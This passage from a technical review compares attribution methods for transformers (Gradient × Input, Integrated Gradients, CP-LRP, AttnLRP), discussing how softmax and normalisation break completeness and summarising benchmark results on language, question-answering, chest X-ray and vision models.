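The query and keys get negative relevance because they direct attention to the smaller value. Integrated Gradients assigns the values more relevance than the whole output because its path starts with equal attention weights, so the larger value, 5, has more weight along the path than at the end.

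The softmax also saturates. The slope of an attention weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1 - A)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Gradient × Input can therefore give the queries and keys almost no relevance when one token has nearly all the attention weight.

### Normalisation and the missing total

Normalisation does more damage to completeness. RMSNorm, the version in Llama models, divides each number by the typical size of all $N$ numbers in the token's list:

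$$f_j(x) = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k x_k^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, an older version, subtracts the mean, then divides by the standard deviation. Both versions also multiply the results by learned weights.

Doubling every input leaves the output almost unchanged. By the earlier scaling argument, the Gradient × Input relevances sum to the rate at which the output grows when all the inputs are scaled up by the same factor, so here they sum to almost zero. For the inputs 3 and 4, the first output is 0.85, but its relevances are 0.54 and −0.54.

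Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, credit Ali and colleagues (2022) with the exact result for LayerNorm. The share of relevance that disappears is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \varepsilon}.$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance is left. In a whole transformer, residual connections carry some relevance around the normalisation, so the total need not be exactly zero. But on 200 factual prompts, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* reports a normalised gap of 1.01 between the sum of the Gradient × Input relevances and the target score, where a sum of zero would give a gap of 1.

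Integrated Gradients remains complete in theory, but normalisation makes the integral harder to compute. On a straight path from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the RMSNorm output reaches more than 99% of its final value in the first 1/300 of the path. A sum over 300 equal steps would therefore miss nearly all of the rise. Residual connections should make the problem less extreme in a full transformer, and comparing the sum of the relevances with the difference in scores would reveal any error.

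### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Ali and colleagues adapted LRP by treating the attention weights and the denominator in each normalisation layer as constants. Attention then becomes a weighted sum of the values with fixed weights, and normalisation becomes a linear layer. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation. It applies the LRP-all rule for LSTMs to attention, with the weights as gates and the values as signals, so the queries and keys get no relevance.

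This omission could matter for question answering. In a transformer that answers "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the word "cyan" may affect the answer partly by directing attention to the right object, and CP-LRP would leave out that part of the word's effect.

Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to fill this gap. Its equal split sends half of the output's relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. The weights pass theirs back through the softmax to the scores, which divide it equally between queries and keys. For the softmax, the rule is

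$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big),$$

where $i$ and $k$ run over the tokens that one token attends to.

The softmax step does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it should not, because a softmax over $N$ scores outputs $1/N$ for each when all scores are zero. They treat this default output as a hidden bias that absorbs relevance. In the worked example, it absorbs 1.45 of the original 2.30. Ali and colleagues preferred strict conservation, but Achtibat and colleagues found that most ways of enforcing it in the softmax can make the relevances numerically unstable.

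Both methods treat normalisation the same way. Achtibat and colleagues show that this rule also follows from Deep Taylor Decomposition if the root point is zero and the expansion has no bias term. They derive the equal split from the Shapley value with a zero baseline, which gives each of $N$ factors $1/N$ of a product. If the product is split one pair at a time, the result can still depend on how the network groups its multiplications, as in the earlier three-factor example.

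### LRP as a modified gradient

In their 2025 study of language models, Arras and colleagues proved that both methods are Gradient × Input on a modified forward pass. The modification leaves every neuron's value unchanged but makes the software treat certain quantities, marked below with square brackets, as constants when it computes gradients.

Let $\delta_y$ be the modified gradient of the target score with respect to a neuron $y$, and let its relevance be $R_y = y\,\delta_y$. Suppose $y$ is the product of an attention weight $A$ and a value $V$. CP-LRP computes it as

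$$y = [A]\,V.$$

The gradient for $V$ is $A\,\delta_y$, so its relevance is $VA\,\delta_y = R_y$. The gradient for $A$ is zero, and so is its relevance. AttnLRP instead writes

$$y = \tfrac12 AV + \big[\tfrac12 AV\big].$$

The output is still $AV$, but only the first half passes a gradient back. The gradient for $A$ is $\tfrac12 V\delta_y$, so $A$ and $V$ each get a relevance of $\tfrac12 R_y$.

AttnLRP needs no change to the softmax. The slope of weight $A_k$ with respect to score $Z_i$ is $A_i(1 - A_i)$ if $k = i$ and $-A_kA_i$ otherwise. The chain rule therefore gives

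$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\sum_k \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial Z_i}\,\delta_{A_k} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big),$$

which is the AttnLRP rule. Weighted sums need no change either, because the ε-rule already matches Gradient × Input there. The remaining changes are as follows.

| Operation | Modified form | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function $g$ | $z\,[g(z)/z]$ | Passes relevance through unchanged |
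| RMSNorm with denominator $s$ | $x_j/[s]$ | Makes normalisation linear |
| Weighted sum under the α1β0-rule | $z^+\,[z/z^+]$ | Uses only positive contributions |

In the last row, $z^+$ is the sum of the positive contributions, including a positive bias. This row shows that the approach also covers the rule that performed best on CLEVR, though neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP needs it.

CP-LRP treats the attention weights, denominators and activation ratios as constants, which makes the standard transformer a linear function of its token embeddings, apart from biases. Its attributions are then weight × value for this linear network, which is specific to one input. They are complete for the linear network, but they do not show how attention would change if a token were missing.

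Computing AttnLRP with the modified gradient was also 1.8 to 2 times faster on BERT-base, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times faster on Llama-3.2-1B, than with the toolbox that Achtibat and colleagues released. The modified gradient never divides by a neuron's value, so it doesn't need the small stabilising number in the ε-rule. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same approach for forecasting models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead builds a general implementation by applying LRP to the graph of operations that the software already records for computing gradients.

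### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on a task in which grammar determines the relevant word. A language model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". The test has about 28,600 sentences from Wikipedia, each with at least one noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. The explained score is the logit of the form the model chose minus the logit of the other form.

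The ground-truth mask contains the subject, which a grammar parser identified. Mass accuracy is the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject's tokens. The models chose correctly in 92% to 97% of cases, and the comparison uses only those cases. The study uses "LRP" to mean CP-LRP.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
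| AttnLRP | 0.260 | 0.224 | 0.318 | 0.351 | 0.387 | 0.364 |
| CP-LRP | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 0.407 | 0.221 | 0.241 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.255 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.143 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.183 | 0.192 |
| Chance | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

Both forms of LRP, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, beat Gradient × Input on every model, and Gradient × Input did no better than chance on GPT2-small. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain this difference, since the models have mostly similar components.

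Under another of their measures, an explanation should assign positive relevance to the subject and zero or negative relevance to every other token. Both forms of LRP scored worse than random numbers on it. Arras and colleagues rejected the measure and kept the methods. This is reasonable, because a word such as "these" can also be evidence for the plural. But the same argument applies to mass accuracy, which counts relevance on "these" as an error.

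Small mistakes in the masks can also change scores a lot. An earlier benchmark of this kind always marked the first subject in the sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit, a related method that splits the logit among parts of the model, was scored on how highly it ranked the subject. On GPT2-small, it scored about 0.60 with those masks and 0.81 with corrected ones.

The study left out Integrated Gradients because it takes a lot of compute and because users have to choose a baseline and a number of steps, usually with no ground truth to guide them. The compute is a real drawback, but the argument about settings also applies to LRP. Choosing AttnLRP over CP-LRP raised mass accuracy from 0.221 to 0.387 on Llama-3.2-1B but lowered it on GPT-2. The study's masks could have been used to tune Integrated Gradients, and without that method, the comparison doesn't show where it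 would rank.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

You et al. included Integrated Gradients when they tested BERT-base on film reviews. They used versions of the model trained to classify single sentences from the SST dataset and longer reviews from IMDB. They hid one token at a time to get leave-one-out scores, then measured how well each method's relevances correlated with those scores.

They also ran a deletion test, which removes tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measures the gap between the two effects on the output. A larger gap is better.

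| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed much better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores, while AttnLRP had a slightly larger deletion gap. On IMDB, CP-LRP did better on both measures, but the correlations were nearly equal. Integrated Gradients did poorly throughout. Rescaling can reverse signs, as in the linear-attention test, and this may explain part, but probably not all, of the poor result.

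Leave-one-out scores are a weak standard here. They miss repeated evidence, which is common in long reviews, so a low correlation with them doesn't show that a method is wrong. On IMDB, both forms of LRP had deletion gaps more than twice as large as that of the leave-one-out scores.

You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to its softmax rule. The rule uses the slope at the current scores, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a token. To locate the problem, they replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, changing the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, but changing the first six raised it only to 0.29.

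The paper reports that the largest gains come from the middle and later layers on both datasets, but its IMDB figures don't fit this well. There, changing the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, while changing the last two lowered it to 0.20. The replacement removes both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values, so the experiment can't show which one causes the error.

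### Reading comprehension

Achtibat and colleagues tested question answering on SQuAD v2, which extends SQuAD with questions that can't be answered from the passage. They used two language models, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, and only questions the models answered correctly. The table gives the share of questions for which the highest-scored token was in the answer, followed by the overlap between the tokens with positive relevance and the answer. Overlap is the number of tokens the two sets share, divided by the number of tokens in at least one of them.

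| Method | Mixtral, top token | Mixtral, overlap | Flan-T5, top token | Flan-T5, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Of the four methods, only AttnLRP did well on both models. CP-LRP nearly matched it on Flan-T5 but did much worse on Mixtral, where the token CP-LRP ranked highest was in the answer less often than the token Gradient × Input ranked highest. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to Mixtral's extra nonlinear parts. Mixtral uses a softmax to choose which of several MLPs process each token, and its MLPs multiply signals by gates.

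A model that copies a phrase from a passage has to read that phrase and connect it with the question, but the masks count relevance on any connecting words as an error. Achtibat and colleagues accept that the assumption behind the masks is not entirely accurate. They also ran deletion tests, which need no masks, on LLaMA 2-7b. For both film reviews and next-word prediction, the order from best to worst was AttnLRP, CP-LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, which agrees with the CLEVR ranking.

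*Layer-wise Target Propagation* compares gradient methods on SQuAD v2.0 with newer models. The first test replaces the embeddings of the most relevant passage tokens with zeros and measures the probability of the correct next token. The second keeps only the most relevant tokens and measures the same probability. The score is the average probability in the second test minus that in the first, in percentage points.

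| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 74.8 | 32.4 | 81.9 | 62.9 |
| Average attention weights | 72.4 | 27.9 | 79.9 | 55.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.6 | 16.2 | 8.6 | 47.3 |
| Gradient × Input | 29.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Random | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Integrated Gradients beat Gradient × Input on all four models, by widely varying margins. Both lost on every model to a much simpler method that averages the last token's attention weights. Attention weights were less consistent on the IMDB film reviews in the same paper, scoring best of all methods with Llama-2-7B but far below Layer-wise Target Propagation with Llama-3.1-8B.

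The comparison has no LRP variant, but the new method is very close to one. It freezes the normalisation layers, uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, and splits the MLP's gated products equally. By default, it also sends half of the attention signal through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, as AttnLRP does. Its results are therefore indirect evidence that AttnLRP would also do well.

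The paper also varied these shares on IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Sending all the relevance in the attention blocks through the values, as CP-LRP does, lowered the score from 38.3 to 28.4. This is consistent with the subject-verb results, where AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on Llama models, and suggests that CP-LRP's advantage on IMDB reviews with BERT does not extend to Llama models.

### Questions about chest X-rays

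Like the Relation Network, vision-language models answer questions about pictures, but they are transformers trained on much more varied data. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" Experts had drawn boxes around the findings in the X-rays.

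Because a model might look outside those boxes, Xiong and colleagues kept a question only if it passed three checks:

- The model answered it correctly.
- The answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the box.
- The answer stayed the same when the editor changed the rest of the image.

These checks address much of the objection to CLEVR-XAI that nobody knows whether the network used the masked object. The checks left 1,880 questions that the models answered directly and 2,060 that they answered after step-by-step reasoning. The table gives percentages for the direct answers on three sets of X-rays, averaged over the models. Overlap compares the boxes drawn around the marked areas with the experts' boxes, and precision is the share of the marked area inside the experts' boxes.

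| Method | ImaGenome, overlap | ImaGenome, precision | VinDR-CXR, overlap | VinDR-CXR, precision | PadChest-GR, overlap | PadChest-GR, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 33.9 |
| LRP | 5.7 | 22.6 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 11.8 |

Gradient-weighted attention covered at least 99.9% of the experts' boxes on every dataset, with precision almost equal to overlap, so it was evidently marking nearly the whole image. Its scores, including the seemingly good ones on ImaGenome, are therefore roughly what a method that gives no information about location would get.

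By that standard, Integrated Gradients has poor overlap on two of the three datasets, but on all three its precision is higher than that of marking everything. It tends to mark small areas, which fall inside the expert's box more often than by chance. Covering only 13% to 30% of the box lowers its overlap score, even though the model may need only part of the finding.

LRP did worse on both measures than marking everything. Xiong and colleagues list LRP among the attention-based methods, so the result may not apply to AttnLRP. Their table does not include Gradient × Input. Their own method did best overall. It hides one anatomical region at a time and measures the effect on the answer. It reached overlaps of 54.3%, 14.9% and 33.0%, helped by a list of regions the other methods did not have.

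### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

Achtibat and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, which treats patches of a photograph as tokens. They measured the difference between removing the least relevant patches first and removing the most relevant patches first.

| Method | Deletion gap |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 |
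| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 |

The order again matches the CLEVR ranking. Changing the rule for the linear layers more than doubled the score, while changing the rule for attention hardly affected it. The ε-rule was also the weak choice for images on the Relation Network, and Achtibat and colleagues likewise saw visible noise in vision transformers but not in language models. They say accurate heatmaps depend on adjusting $\gamma$, which again raises the problem of tuning without ground truth. Samek co-wrote both this study and the CLEVR one, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

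*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) independently compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, including a convolutional network and several kinds of transformer. It measured faithfulness, location accuracy, stability, heatmap concentration and computing time. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. For instance, gradient methods did worse on Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows of the image.

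Some of the apparent differences between the methods came from the measures used to compare them. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored best on convolutional networks and most transformers when the test used boxes around the objects, but tests with exact masks showed that much of this lead arose because the box test was easy. Nishankar and colleagues also found that the methods scored nearly the same on one common measure of faithfulness.

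The study tests Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients on all eight classifiers, but it tests AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16 and no form of LRP on the convolutional network. It therefore can't show whether LRP's lead on CLEVR carries over. The name LRP also covers different rules in the two settings. The α1β0-rule performed best on CLEVR, while AttnLRP uses the γ-rule or ε-rule together with rules for attention that the Relation Network did not need.
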